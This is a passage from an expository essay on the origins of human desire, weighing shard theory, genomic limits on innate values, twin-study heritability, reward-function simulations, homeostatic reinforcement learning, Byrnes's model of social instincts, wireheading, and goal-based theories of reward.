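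Crude planning develops next. The baby can already predict the effects of its movements, so reward can strengthen a rule such as "if this movement will bring a pouch into view, make it". By now other rewards have built up other tendencies, such as approaching friendly adults. A baby that keeps turning back and forth between the juice and the adult gets neither, so learning favours plans that settle the conflict. Pope and Turner compare this process to bidding. Each tendency bids for plans that lead to its own reward, juice or company, and the baby acts on the plan that wins.

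They call each of these tendencies a shard, meaning an influence on decisions that becomes active only in certain contexts. On their theory, human values are made of shards. Ben's love of the Blue Jackets might affect what he does when he sees a sports page or a free evening in his calendar, but not which dentist he chooses. The stored shard resembles a standing desire, and its activation resembles an occurrent one.

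Pope and Turner give a different answer to the question about the baby's mother. They think her presence need not enter the reward function at all. Past rewards built a juice shard to favour the kinds of plans that used to lead to juice, and it can do this without predicting any reward. The child then wants juice rather than sweetness or reward. The shard now works through a concept and adjusts to new surroundings, which is a good part of what we normally mean by wanting something. Someone who thinks that an intrinsic desire must itself be a source of reward will still say that the child has only a sophisticated habit.

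#### Which thoughts get the credit

When a reward arrives, the brain has to determine which of its recent activities to strengthen, a problem called credit assignment. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward signal, which strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. These thoughts become more likely in similar situations, and a friendship shard starts to form.

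What the person ends up wanting depends heavily on how the brain assigns credit for the reward. If most of the credit goes to "tell a joke", they may come to love getting laughs, but if the same reward is credited mostly to "see my friend", they may come to love the friend. This helps to explain how people with similar rewards end up wanting different things. But the theory predicts little about any particular person until someone specifies how the brain assigns credit, and Pope and Turner suspect only that people begin with a crude method and learn better ones.

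#### Later criticism

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope argued for the learning assumptions partly by comparing the brain to modern AI. Language models learn most of what they can do from predicting text, and a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning then steers them. Pope thinks the brain works in a very similar way. The comparison shows that prediction and reward can produce complicated behaviour. It is weaker evidence about where wants come from, because people who already had human wants wrote the text the models learn from, and a baby starts with no such record to copy.

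Pope also said that reward and prediction explain most, but not all, of how people learn. The other factors Pope mentioned include a probable bias in infants towards looking at faces, the physical layout of the brain and the amount of noise in its neurons. Of the three kinds of innate prior, shard theory includes innate reward signals and some innate learning biases, but gives little role to innate standing desires beyond reflexes such as pulling a hand from a hot stove.

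Lawrence Chan's summary of shard theory, repeated in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, includes the claim that the formation of values depends a lot on the order of experiences and relatively little on the design of the learner. The 2024 essay *shard theory is it true for humans* objects that a dog given a person's experiences would probably still end up with a dog's values. One reader replied that a dog has different rewards and abilities from a person, and that the claim holds only when these are the same. With that restriction, the claim survives the objection but is much less interesting, because rewards and abilities are a large part of what believers in innate motivation think is innate.

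The same essay grants that the theory fits conditioning well, as when Pavlov's dogs began to salivate at the footsteps of the assistant who fed them, but finds that it leaves less room for deliberate control. Neuroscientists distinguish one brain network that responds to whatever is striking from another that directs attention according to a person's goals, as when a student follows a dull lecture to pass a course. A critic in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* similarly considers the theory better suited to animals than to adult people. This objection is more about how adults choose than about where their goals came from, since the student's goal of passing the course may itself have grown out of earlier rewards.

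Other critics asked how a collection of reflexes becomes something that plans and negotiates, and Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. The idea of bidding for control is not new, and it does not favour learning, because the bidders could be innate, learned or a mixture. On one account of the lamprey, a simple jawless fish, separate brain regions for tracking prey, fleeing and building nests compete for control of the muscles, and the strongest bid wins.

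### Why the genome might not reach learned concepts

Turner argues separately that most human values could not be innate, even if it would have been useful for them to be. The argument starts with engineers who want to build an AI system that values trees. They could try to write a program that counts the trees in the system's model of the world. But they cannot write it before training, because nobody can say yet which parts of the network will represent trees, or how.

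According to Turner, evolution faced the same obstacle with people. A person's genes are in place before the person learns what death is, and the concept is probably stored in different neurons in different people. The genes therefore cannot lay down a circuit before birth that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner and who has higher status.

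Signals from the senses, by contrast, arrive at predictable places. Turner accepts that there could be an innate detector for cute faces that is wired to the cells carrying signals out of the eye and triggers a reward. On this view, the innate part of motivation consists mostly of fairly simple circuits that respond to such signals, and the rest of motivation must be learned.

Turner also argues against the idea that concepts settle in roughly the same place in everyone. People who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain, so a circuit that relied on the concept of a person being in the usual place would miss it, yet blind people care about others. This is a good argument against a fixed location, but it does not rule out a circuit that finds a concept in some other way, such as by what tends to accompany it. Pope described several such mechanisms in the AXRP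 interview.

The argument also applies only to concepts that people learn, and it does not show which ones they learn. If people learn the concept of death, a circuit cannot be wired to it in advance. But someone who believes that infants are born with a concept of other agents can accept everything Turner says about trees and conclude that the argument does not apply to agents.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought the whole argument was mistaken. Genes build hearts and spines without needing a finished one to copy, and natural selection keeps the versions that work, so he saw no reason why fears should be different. Pope replied that evolution is constrained here, much as chemistry constrains what can happen in a cell, and that the interesting question is how evolution works within those constraints. Pope's argument is stronger, since a heart's structure does not come from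 what its owner experiences. But Miller is right that an obstacle to one mechanism is not evidence that evolution did not produce another.

In 2022 Turner put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events of this kind at about 8%, then lowered it to 3% in August of that year. Turner raised the estimate to 30% in October 2024 because of gradient routing, a training method that confines some of what an artificial network learns to a chosen region. The method suggested that genes might be able to do something similar in the cortex.

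### The counting argument

People sometimes confuse Turner's argument with a simpler one about numbers. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can carry two bits of information because there are four possible bases, for a total of about 6 billion bits. The brain has trillions of synapses, perhaps 100 trillion, and recording a single bit about each of 100 trillion synapses would take more than 16,000 times as much information. People who make this argument conclude that genes cannot specify the brain's wiring, so people must learn what they want.

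The calculation shows that the genome cannot contain a separate entry for every synapse, but a short rule can specify a large structure. "Connect each cell to its hundred nearest neighbours" would fix the wiring of a brain of any size, and a program of a few lines can print a trillion digits of pi. Genes can also rely on the environment. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, pointed out that children everywhere grow up among objects that obey the same physics, so the genome does not have to encode everything a child comes to understand about objects.

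A modest set of innate desires would also take up little room. A thousand desires at a thousand bits each would need a million bits, or one six-thousandth of the genome's total. The genome's capacity therefore doesn't settle whether people are born with two intrinsic desires or several hundred. Turner's argument would apply even to a single desire and a genome of unlimited size, because it concerns where a concept will be stored rather than how much room there is to describe it.

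### The objection from heritable values

Miller's main objection was that shard theory is close to a blank-slate theory, and that studies of twins refute such theories. Twin researchers compare identical pairs, who share all their genes, with fraternal pairs, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Let h² be the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, and c² the share that goes with growing up in the same home. If genes and homes simply add up, identical twins should correlate by h² + c² and fraternal twins by ½h² + c². Rearranging gives

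h² = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)

c² = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation

For example, *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* reports correlations for cooperativeness of 0.59 in identical twins and 0.40 in fraternal twins. These give a heritability (h²) of 0.38 and a c² of 0.21. The remaining 0.41 covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

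Miller lists heritable preferences in food, sex, money, religion and morals, and says political values are about 40% heritable. He also cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Tinca Polderman and colleagues, which found an average heritability of 0.49 across almost 18,000 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The review *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports this result as about 50%. The average includes many traits that are not values, but *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* describes values and personality traits as similarly heritable. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a study of young adult twins, found an average heritability of 34%, though concern for the environment reached 53%.

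So Miller is right that values are moderately heritable, but he goes too far in calling the effects of the family home typically negligible. *Missing compared to what?* puts the average effect of the home in the same meta-analysis at 0.17, about a third of the genetic figure, although Polderman and colleagues themselves judged the data inconsistent with a substantial effect. Among the Swedish children, the home accounted for about a fifth of the differences in cooperativeness but none in how strongly they avoided harm.

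All these figures depend on assumptions that *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* sets out. One is that identical twins' environments are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. If people treat identical twins more alike, the resulting similarity is counted as genetic. Another is that couples do not resemble each other in the trait. When they do, as often happens with politics and religion, fraternal twins are more genetically alike than assumed, and the heritability estimate is too low.

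#### Genes without contents

Pope was surprised that anyone took shard theory for a blank-slate theory. He roughly expects genes to account for about half of the variation in any trait, including values. Shard theory concerns how genes produce that variation. In the AXRP interview, Pope gave the example of someone whose genes make sugar unusually rewarding. This person is more likely to grow up loving ice cream, although no gene specifies a love of ice cream. Genes could make religiosity heritable in a similar way, by making awe more rewarding for some people than for others. They could also change how fast parts of the brain learn. Turner notes that mathematical ability is heritable too, and that evolution is unlikely to have built in mathematics itself.

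Heritability cannot be used to decide between this account and one with innate desires, because it measures differences between people, not how a desire develops. If tall children were picked for basketball, won praise for it and came to love the game, their love of basketball would be heritable because genes affect height, even though they learned it from reward. Conversely, if all babies liked sugar equally, the liking could be entirely innate, but there would be no differences for genes to explain. Miller's own list of heritable traits includes voter turnout, though nobody thinks the desire to vote is innate.

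Twin studies count against the idea that everyone starts with the same reward system and only experience makes people's values differ. The heritability of intelligence also rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, whereas Miller thought shard theory implied that heritability should fall as children gain experience. Byrnes does not find the rise surprising, because people with similar innate rewards tend to find their way to similar lives and opinions, but only over time. A sheltered girl whose temperament suits her to authoritarian politics cannot adopt them until she comes across the arguments. Some innate rewards also change with age, as sexual ones do at puberty.

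This seems a fair explanation of the timing, but Byrnes admits to not knowing what kind of reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing. A taste for sugar easily explains a desire for ice cream, but nobody has explained most political and moral values as clearly. Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, supply a small part of such an explanation. They added up many genetic variants linked to neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, into a score for each person, and found that these scores were related to people's whole pattern of values. We would expect this if genes affect values through temperament, but also if the variants affect values by some other route.

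### The claim that people learn every desire

Some writers go further than Pope and Turner and claim that people learn all their desires, including those for love, respect and a sense of purpose. A child whose parents celebrate every A comes to crave the grade itself. On this view, social acceptance looks like a universal need only because nearly everyone learns to want it, since rejection leads to isolation and danger nearly everywhere.

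Even this claim requires something innate. Suppose no experience is innately rewarding, so r is always 0, and every state starts with a value of 0. The prediction error is then 0 + γ × 0 − 0 = 0, so the learner never comes to value anything. Random starting values help only temporarily, because with γ below 1 and no reward, learning drives them all towards 0. Parents' praise can make a grade attractive only if the child already values praise, and if the child values praise because it came with treats, the child must have valued treats first.

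Defenders of the view that desires are learned from reward say that this learning starts from pleasure and pain, and they allow that genes make some people more sensitive to particular rewards than others. They therefore need innate reward signals. Whether they can still say that people learn every desire depends on what a desire is. The claim is false on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, because innate reward signals already give a newborn some intrinsic desires. It is closer to true on Pober's theory, where almost every desire depends on a learned cue.

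## The view that innate motives keep shaping desire throughout life

Steven Byrnes and others think that innate motives keep correcting what people want throughout their lives. On this view, Ben still loves the Blue Jackets only because something about following them, perhaps the excitement or the company, still produces reward. Alternatively, the innate reward signals that learning needs might matter only at the start, and the desires they produce in childhood could then continue without them.

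### Why evolution would build reward functions

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used simulations to test whether it is therefore best to reward a learning animal only for what raises its fitness. They called a reward function optimal for a given learner if it leads to the highest average fitness across the environments the learner might be born into.

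In their first experiment, each agent lived for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners changed from one life to the next, so every agent had to learn where things were. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did nothing for fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst soon returned after a drink. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and this one did best:

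| Agent's state | Gain in fitness | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A meal kept hunger away for only one step, so the agents were nearly always hungry and the first two rows matter most. Thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04, although it made no difference to fitness at that moment. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst. But when avoiding thirst was too rewarding, agents did not eat often enough.

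The learning rule in these agents eventually finds the best behaviour for any fixed reward function, so an agent rewarded only for being fed should learn that it has to drink. An agent that also has an innate aversion to thirst learns this much sooner.

The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. Food escaped soon after a box opened, so the agent had to open a closed box and eat at once. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made hunger less unpleasant while a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes while there was still nothing to eat, so they were ready when food appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward function had to start learning about the boxes when the food appeared.

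The early box-opening is closer to an innate liking for opening boxes than to play and curiosity, to which Singh and colleagues compare it, because their search covered only rewards based on hunger and the state of the boxes. The agents could not have learned this liking by associating boxes with food, because they had not yet come across any food.

Evolution doesn't search through every possible reward function, so it can produce one that works but isn't the best. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, simulated a population in which agents gained energy by eating and lost it by moving. Agents with more energy were more likely to survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherited their reward functions with random mutations. A positive reward for food evolved from random starting points. The reward for movement became slightly negative in some cases,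 which saves energy, but strongly positive in others, which can make agents too active to forage efficiently.

These simulated agents keep the same reward function for life because the programmers designed them that way, so the simulations cannot show that real animals do. But they suggest why a fixed reward function would be useful. In the first experiment, the reward function captured the fact that drinking helps, which was true in every environment, and learning captured where the water was. If the water moved halfway through a life, an agent that still found thirst unpleasant could learn the new location, while one that had kept only its old habits could not.

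The philosopher David Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, gives a more general reason for animals to have preferences. By preferences he means states that rank the available actions according to the animal's needs and surroundings. He points out that an animal with a separate body part for every activity would be enormous, and most of its parts would be idle most of the time. Real animals use the same limbs for many things, and a dog cannot walk and scratch at once, so something has to determine which it does. Ranking actions by value is one efficient way to do this when their benefits and drawbacks vary, but it is not the only way. Giant sea slugs, for example, eat other slugs' eggs but not their own, because while laying they release a hormone that stops their mouths from moving.

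Spurrett also argues that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. A model-free learner can rank its actions without storing a model of the world, and such a model is useless to an animal unless it affects what the animal does. This explains why an animal needs up-to-date rankings all its life, but it doesn't establish how many of them are innate.

### Reward as the reduction of need

Food becomes less rewarding as an animal fills up. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, explain this by deriving reward from the body's needs. The body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a set point. Drive measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

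reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose drive is the square of the deficit, and reward is the reduction in drive. If an animal is 6 units short of food and eats 2, its deficit falls to 4 and its reward is 36 − 16 = 20. If it is only 2 units short, the same meal brings a reward of 4 − 0 = 4. If it is already full, the meal takes it 2 units past the set point, and the reward is 0 − 4 = −4. The same food can be a large reward, a small one or a punishment without the animal learning anything new about it.

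When an animal has several needs, Keramati and Gutkin calculate its drive by raising each deficit to a power, adding the results and taking a root of the total. For example, drive could be the square root of the sum of the fourth powers. If an animal is 2 units short of food and has no other needs, eating 2 units is again worth 4. If it is also 6 units short of water, the same food is worth only about 0.2. This reproduces the finding that one strong need makes satisfying another less rewarding, as when hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

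Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted deviation from the set points. The proof depends on discounting. Without it, the gains and losses along the way cancel out, and the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that nearly starved before eating would collect as much reward as one that ate straight away. With discounting, the animal that ate straight away collects more, because later rewards count for less.

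The brain has to estimate a meal's benefit before the meal is digested. In one experiment Keramati and Gutkin model, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. A new key then delivered water to the mouths of one group and directly into the stomachs of another. Only the animals that could taste the water took to the new key, though the same amount of water satisfied animals by either route. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain calculates reward from what the taste predicts. On their account, saccharin is rewarding because its sweetness makes the brain overestimate how much it will reduce hunger.

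The prediction could be innate or learned. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) fitted the model to rats' choices between salt solutions. The model also reproduced how the rats' dopamine responses to sodium depended on need. The researchers assumed that the taste of sodium has an innate starting value, which experience then corrects.

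### Byrnes's account

A need for salt or water is much easier to measure than a need for friends. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes tries to explain how innate motives could respond to other people and to things that are not present. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, and it starts out close to random. The cortex learns a model of the world. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which issue rewards and trigger innate reactions.

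Genes can build a brainstem circuit that reacts to small, dark, skittering things, but if they have no access to learned concepts, they cannot connect this circuit to the concept of a spider. Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors between the two subsystems. When someone sees a spider, the brainstem reacts, and a predictor learns which activity in the cortex goes with the reaction. Later, the word "spider" produces similar activity, and the predictor's output is enough to trigger the reaction. This is why people get nervous when told there is a spider behind them.

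Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that the predictors must affect the reward signal, not just the learned value of a situation. Suppose the brain sent a negative reward only while a spider was in view. People might fear unseen spiders at first, because these resemble visible ones, but they would soon learn that nothing bad happens when they shut their eyes. If the thought of a nearby spider also triggers a negative reward, shutting their eyes doesn't help.

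In the same essay, Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. He thinks a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares the process to a demon that edits an agent's desires. If the agent wants something with a strength of 10 and getting it brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. Byrnes believes this continues into adulthood. An adult who finds a new hobby entirely miserable and embarrassing might try it once more, but probably not ten more times. He allows for exceptions such as filial imprinting, in which a young animal fixes on a parent during an early learning period that ends permanently.

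Sexual rewards change at puberty, so an innate motive need not be active at birth. Someone who thinks innate motives only get learning started could treat puberty as a second start. Hunger is harder to explain this way, because it changes how rewarding food is several times a day.

### Sympathy and the wish to be liked

Byrnes's main example is a circuit that he thinks lies behind both compassion and spite. Suppose Ana sees her friend Tom in pain:

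1. Innate detectors for faces and voices switch on a signal in Ana's Steering Subsystem that marks her as thinking about another person.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns her attention away from her own bodily feelings. The parts of her cortex that represent feelings settle on whatever fits what she is looking at, which is Tom's pain.
3. A predictor that learned from Ana's own pleasure and displeasure now indicates displeasure. Because the signal for another person is on, her Steering Subsystem treats the displeasure as Tom's.
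4. If her brain currently classes Tom as a friend, she gets a negative reward. If it classes him as an enemy, she gets a positive one. The reward is larger if dealing with Tom feels important to her.

Helping Tom stops the negative reward, so Ana comes to want him to be well. But looking away also stops it, and Byrnes accepts that, because of sympathy, people also learn to ignore suffering.

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want others to like them. It responds strongly when someone makes eye contact with Ana or comes up to speak to her, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. So the reward often follows signs that someone is pleased with Ana in particular, and she comes to want approval as well as other people's happiness. Byrnes partly uses this wish for approval to explain why people don't always look away. Ana enjoys thinking of herself as someone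 others would admire for her compassion.

People also care about those they will never meet. According to *Reward Function Design* (2025), the predictor that recognises other people learns only when someone is physically present, though it still responds to thoughts about people at other times. Ana therefore doesn't learn to stop caring about Tom when he moves abroad. Sympathy for absent people survives because some of the learning stops, which limits Byrnes's claim that reward constantly corrects desires.

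Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems and the predictors, but calls his examples of social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. Rats will free a trapped rat if they are friendly towards it. He points out that they might do so simply because they find a happy rat's squeaks rewarding.

A reader of *Social drives 1* raised several apparent counterexamples, including envy of a friend's success, compassion for an injured enemy and guilt over something nobody will discover. Byrnes replied that envy is a frustrated craving rather than a social instinct, that people can switch within a second or two between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend, and that the guilty person still half expects someone to find out. The reader found each answer plausible but could not tell whether they came from one consistent model. Byrnes acknowledged the risk of making up explanations afterwards,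 and said he could easily explain either result of most psychological experiments on the subject. That is a serious weakness in a theory of desire. A better test would be to trace the connections of the brain's face detectors, which Byrnes suggests as a way to find the signal for another person.

Beren Millidge has proposed a simpler theory in which empathy needs no special circuit. In his account, the brain learns to predict its own rewards, and these predictions extend to other people's pain because it resembles one's own. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. Seeing someone else stub a toe doesn't hurt, so a learner with no innate sympathy should soon stop minding. This is a good reason to think that lasting sympathy needs its own source of reward, though not necessarily the circuit Byrnes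 describes.

### Is hunger a desire?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2017 that hunger is not a desire. One way to develop this idea is to treat hunger as an input that changes how strongly people desire particular things. Someone who likes pizza still likes it after a large lunch, but how hungry they are affects how much they want it now. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe a similar theory, in which bodily state adjusts how much an animal wants something it likes. They support it with evidence that animals approach food faster when they are hungrier, and that their speed changes immediately, whatever their previous training.

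Byrnes proposes that part of the brain learns to estimate how much food a plan would provide. On this account, the hypothalamus makes plans with plenty of food more desirable when someone is hungry and less desirable when they have eaten too much.

The dehydrated young rats fit this picture well, since they had the bodily signal but no learned desire that the signal could strengthen. The homeostatic model is also compatible with what Schroeder could answer, that the rats already wanted enough water in their bodies. The deficit is an input to the reward function in that model, but the model also rewards the agent for reducing it. Still, hunger alone doesn't tell an animal what to look for. It seems better to say that a hungry adult has a learned desire to eat, and that hunger makes it strong. If that's right, an innate motive can influence someone's desires every day of their life without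 being a desire itself.

### Are science and love only means to reward?

If innate rewards maintain every desire, a physicist may seem to care about physics only as a means to approval, and a father may seem to love his daughter only for the pleasant feelings she gives him. Butlin's later paper *AI Alignment and Human Reward* might seem to encourage this impression. It suggests that a person's innate reward function describes their most fundamental values, because they learn all their other values from it, including those they place on books, sports and particular friendships.

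On Byrnes's account, though, the father's desire is about his daughter. Reward explains how he came to have this desire and why it lasts, but he is not trying to get reward. Similarly, Ben could not care about hockey if his brain had no oxygen, but he doesn't watch hockey to get oxygen. Unlike oxygen, reward helps determine which things he cares about. That makes it a cause of his interest in hockey rather than his reason for watching.

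Innate rewards may also be less primitive than the objection assumes. Singh and colleagues cite a large body of evidence that animals' motivation to explore and play does not come from learning to associate these activities with food or other basic needs. They therefore count curiosity as a primary reward. Butlin likewise cites the proposal that people find progress in learning rewarding. If so, a physicist could enjoy finding things out without anyone's approval.

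Part of the objection remains. If Byrnes is right, a father would gradually stop loving a daughter who permanently stopped producing any reward in him. Many people think love should not depend on reward. Byrnes says he would mind very much if his hypothalamus and brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children. His present love gives him a reason to resist that change, but he might not succeed.

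### Why not stimulate the reward system directly?

An agent that wanted only reward should choose electrodes in its brain over food or friends if the electrodes produced more reward. Few people find this option, known as wireheading, attractive, so critics can argue that people are not reward-learning agents.

Byrnes replies that such agents judge plans by their present desires, not by the reward the plans would bring. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward function would respond strongly if they took it, but they can decide using only their learned value function, which rates taking the drug as bad. Some people with addictions also take naltrexone, which makes opioids less rewarding, and so in effect change their reward function to match their values.

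Byrnes gives two main reasons why people's desires settle on things like sweets and friends instead of on the reward signal itself. First, learning tends to credit whatever came just before the reward, and the taste of a sweet comes before the signal it causes. Second, children find out about sweets long before they find out about neurons. By the time they learn that a brain signal accompanies the taste, the sweet already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error and they learn no new desire, as in the blocking experiment with rats.

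Byrnes thinks most people have a weak desire for reward itself, alongside many others. His reply explains why someone who has never tried electrical stimulation might refuse it. It works less well for someone who has tried it, because the stimulation would have produced a large positive prediction error and begun to change what they want. The rats that chose pressing a bar for brain stimulation over food had already felt its effects. If reward keeps correcting desires throughout life, as Byrnes believes, then a person's earlier desires protect them mainly by keeping them from trying the stimulation at all.

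## The view that goals define reward, and the view that reward is evidence of value

Reward seems to have two roles in people. It has to be a signal they can learn from, so it should be simple enough to be innate, like the response to sugar. It also has to be what they ultimately try to achieve, because a reinforcement learner aims to collect as much reward as it can. In May 2026, de Font-Reaulx used the name "the puzzle of reward" for the difficulty of finding one thing that fills both roles. People can learn from the response to sugar, but it is a poor candidate for what a father wants when he wants his daughter to flourish. If it were what he wanted, he would be satisfied by wireheading, the direct stimulation of his reward system. Her flourishing is a much better candidate, but it is hard to see how genes could build a detector for it.

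One solution is that people's goals determine what rewards them, so a learned goal can produce a teaching signal. De Font-Reaulx instead separates the teaching signal from what the mind is trying to achieve, and treats the first as evidence about the second.

### Goals as set points

Juechems and Summerfield extend the homeostatic model of hunger to goals such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. They suggest that people form new set points as they learn, and that the reward for an action is how much closer it brings them to one.

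Suppose Ben decides to see ten Blue Jackets games this season and has seen four. The next game takes him from six short to five short, so it brings a reward of 1. This reward comes from his goal, so it doesn't require an innate liking for hockey.

Goals might also make large choices manageable. A student who chose a career purely by model-based learning would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. Juechems and Summerfield think it more likely that she first decides to become a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to that, such as studying for her exams. They also cite a finding that New York taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even when customers are plentiful. Drivers who only wanted to earn the most for their time would work longest on the busiest days.

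If Ben goes to an eleventh game, the same rule gives him a reward of −1 for passing his set point, though he may enjoy it as much as the first ten. Juechems and Summerfield accept that people do some things only because they like them, such as staying at a party after doing their social duty. Their theory is therefore not a complete account of reward.

Juechems and colleagues tested part of it by having people stock a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Pay depended on the number of the scarcer animal, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned 2 units. Participants gave about equal weight to the numbers of animals on offer and to the current imbalance. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice reduced the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. This fits the idea that the brain computes progress towards a set point. But the experimenters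 paid for balance, so participants may have wanted balance only as a means to money.

### An arbitrary image as a reward

*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines reward as a signal that measures how well an agent is doing at its current goal. It compares two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing. Reaching the friends is rewarding only for the first skier. Similarly, how satisfied runners are with a marathon depends on the time they aimed for. When people are asked to pick the best item from a set, they choose faster if they value the items highly, but when asked to pick the worst, they choose more slowly from such a set. If people responded only to how good the items were, the instruction shouldn't reverse the effect.

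These cases involve things that people already had some reason to care about. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020), in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, tested whether an outcome with no history of reward could also serve as one. Participants had to learn from the outcomes of their choices. Sometimes the outcome was a familiar reward, and sometimes it was an abstract image they had never seen before but were told to treat as a goal. If people can learn only from innate rewards and things associated with them, they should learn nothing from a new image.

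People learned from the images. The published version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, reports that the images also produced reliable reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits. An earlier version, *Executive modulation of brain reward systems endows goals with value*, describes learning from goals and from familiar rewards as qualitatively similar. People who learned well from goals also tended to do well on a separate test of executive function, the set of abilities that includes keeping instructions in mind. The researchers suggest that the prefrontal cortex holds the goal and influences how the reward circuits respond.

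The experiment is good evidence that people can start learning from a new outcome at once, without the repeated pairings that a secondary reinforcer normally needs. It doesn't show that anyone wanted the images for their own sake. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2026) argues that people who follow instructions in experiments may only want to feel capable, avoid boredom or impress the experimenter.

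The brain signals do not settle this either. As with the baby's mother, the image could be a reward itself or merely a cue for one. An image that means "you got it right" could be a cue, because people have been praised for right answers for years. It would help to remove the goal and see whether people still choose the image. If they stop at once, they probably never wanted it the way Ben wants Columbus to win.

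The result is also awkward for Arpaly and Schroeder's theory. If the image itself produced the learning signal, the theory implies that participants briefly had an intrinsic desire for an abstract picture. Arpaly and Schroeder could accept this, or argue that participants desired success, not the picture.

Goals also affect which features of a situation people notice. In one study that Molinaro and Collins describe, people in a brain scanner imagined using objects to anchor a boat or to start a fire. Responses in several areas of the cortex reflected more how useful an object was for the current goal than which object it was. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that an agent's goal gives rise to both its way of dividing up the world and its standard of what is desirable. If so, Masha's habit of sorting lunches into meat and dairy could be left over from a goal she has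 given up, rather than a value she still partly holds.

### Where the goals come from

If goals determine reward, learning from reward cannot easily explain how people get their goals. De Font-Reaulx argues that acquiring a new terminal goal, something a person wants for its own sake, looks like learning. Learning needs a target that makes one result better than another. But in the goal-based view, terminal goals are supposed to provide that target, so a person would need an earlier terminal goal to learn a new one, and another before that to learn the earlier one. Juechems and Summerfield, who see the same problem, say that their argument becomes circular if people choose goals for their reward, and admit that they do not know how people arrive at goals.

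They suggest that simple needs could produce simple goals, which in turn require more complex ones. A hungry person needs money, so wants a job, so wants a law degree. This stops the regress at hunger, but it explains only why someone would want the degree as a means. Rigoli proposes two ways people could come to want new things as ends. One is conditioned reinforcement, much like the process by which Schroeder's baby comes to want its mother for her own sake. The other is imitation, in which a person adopts a goal that someone else is pursuing. Molinaro and Collins report that both children and adults pick up goals from others, and more readily from people in their own group, even when only the colour of a T-shirt marks the group.

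Molinaro and Collins accept the circularity and think it helps explain how interests develop. Reaching a goal produces reward, which raises the stored value of having that goal and makes the person more likely to choose it again. A child who happens to finish a jigsaw may then look for another. They explain some habits and addictions in the same way. This accounts well for how goals grow stronger, but it doesn't explain why the child began the first jigsaw.

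Part of that reason may be that people like making progress. When choosing among learning tasks, they tend to avoid trivial and impossible ones, and move on to harder ones as they improve. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues propose in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* that progress guides people's choice of goals even when it does not yet show in their performance. Children at play also adopt goals with no practical use, such as fighting a dragon, and this may teach them to assign value to whatever they later need to achieve.

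So the regress can end in innate needs, a tendency to imitate or a liking for progress. Each of these is an innate motivational prior, so relying on any of them moves the goal-based view closer to the view it was meant to replace. A defender could instead argue that acquiring a goal need not be learning. Perhaps people pick up some goals as they pick up an accent, without any standard by which the new goal is an improvement. That would stop the regress, but it would not explain why people take up some of the goals around them and not others.

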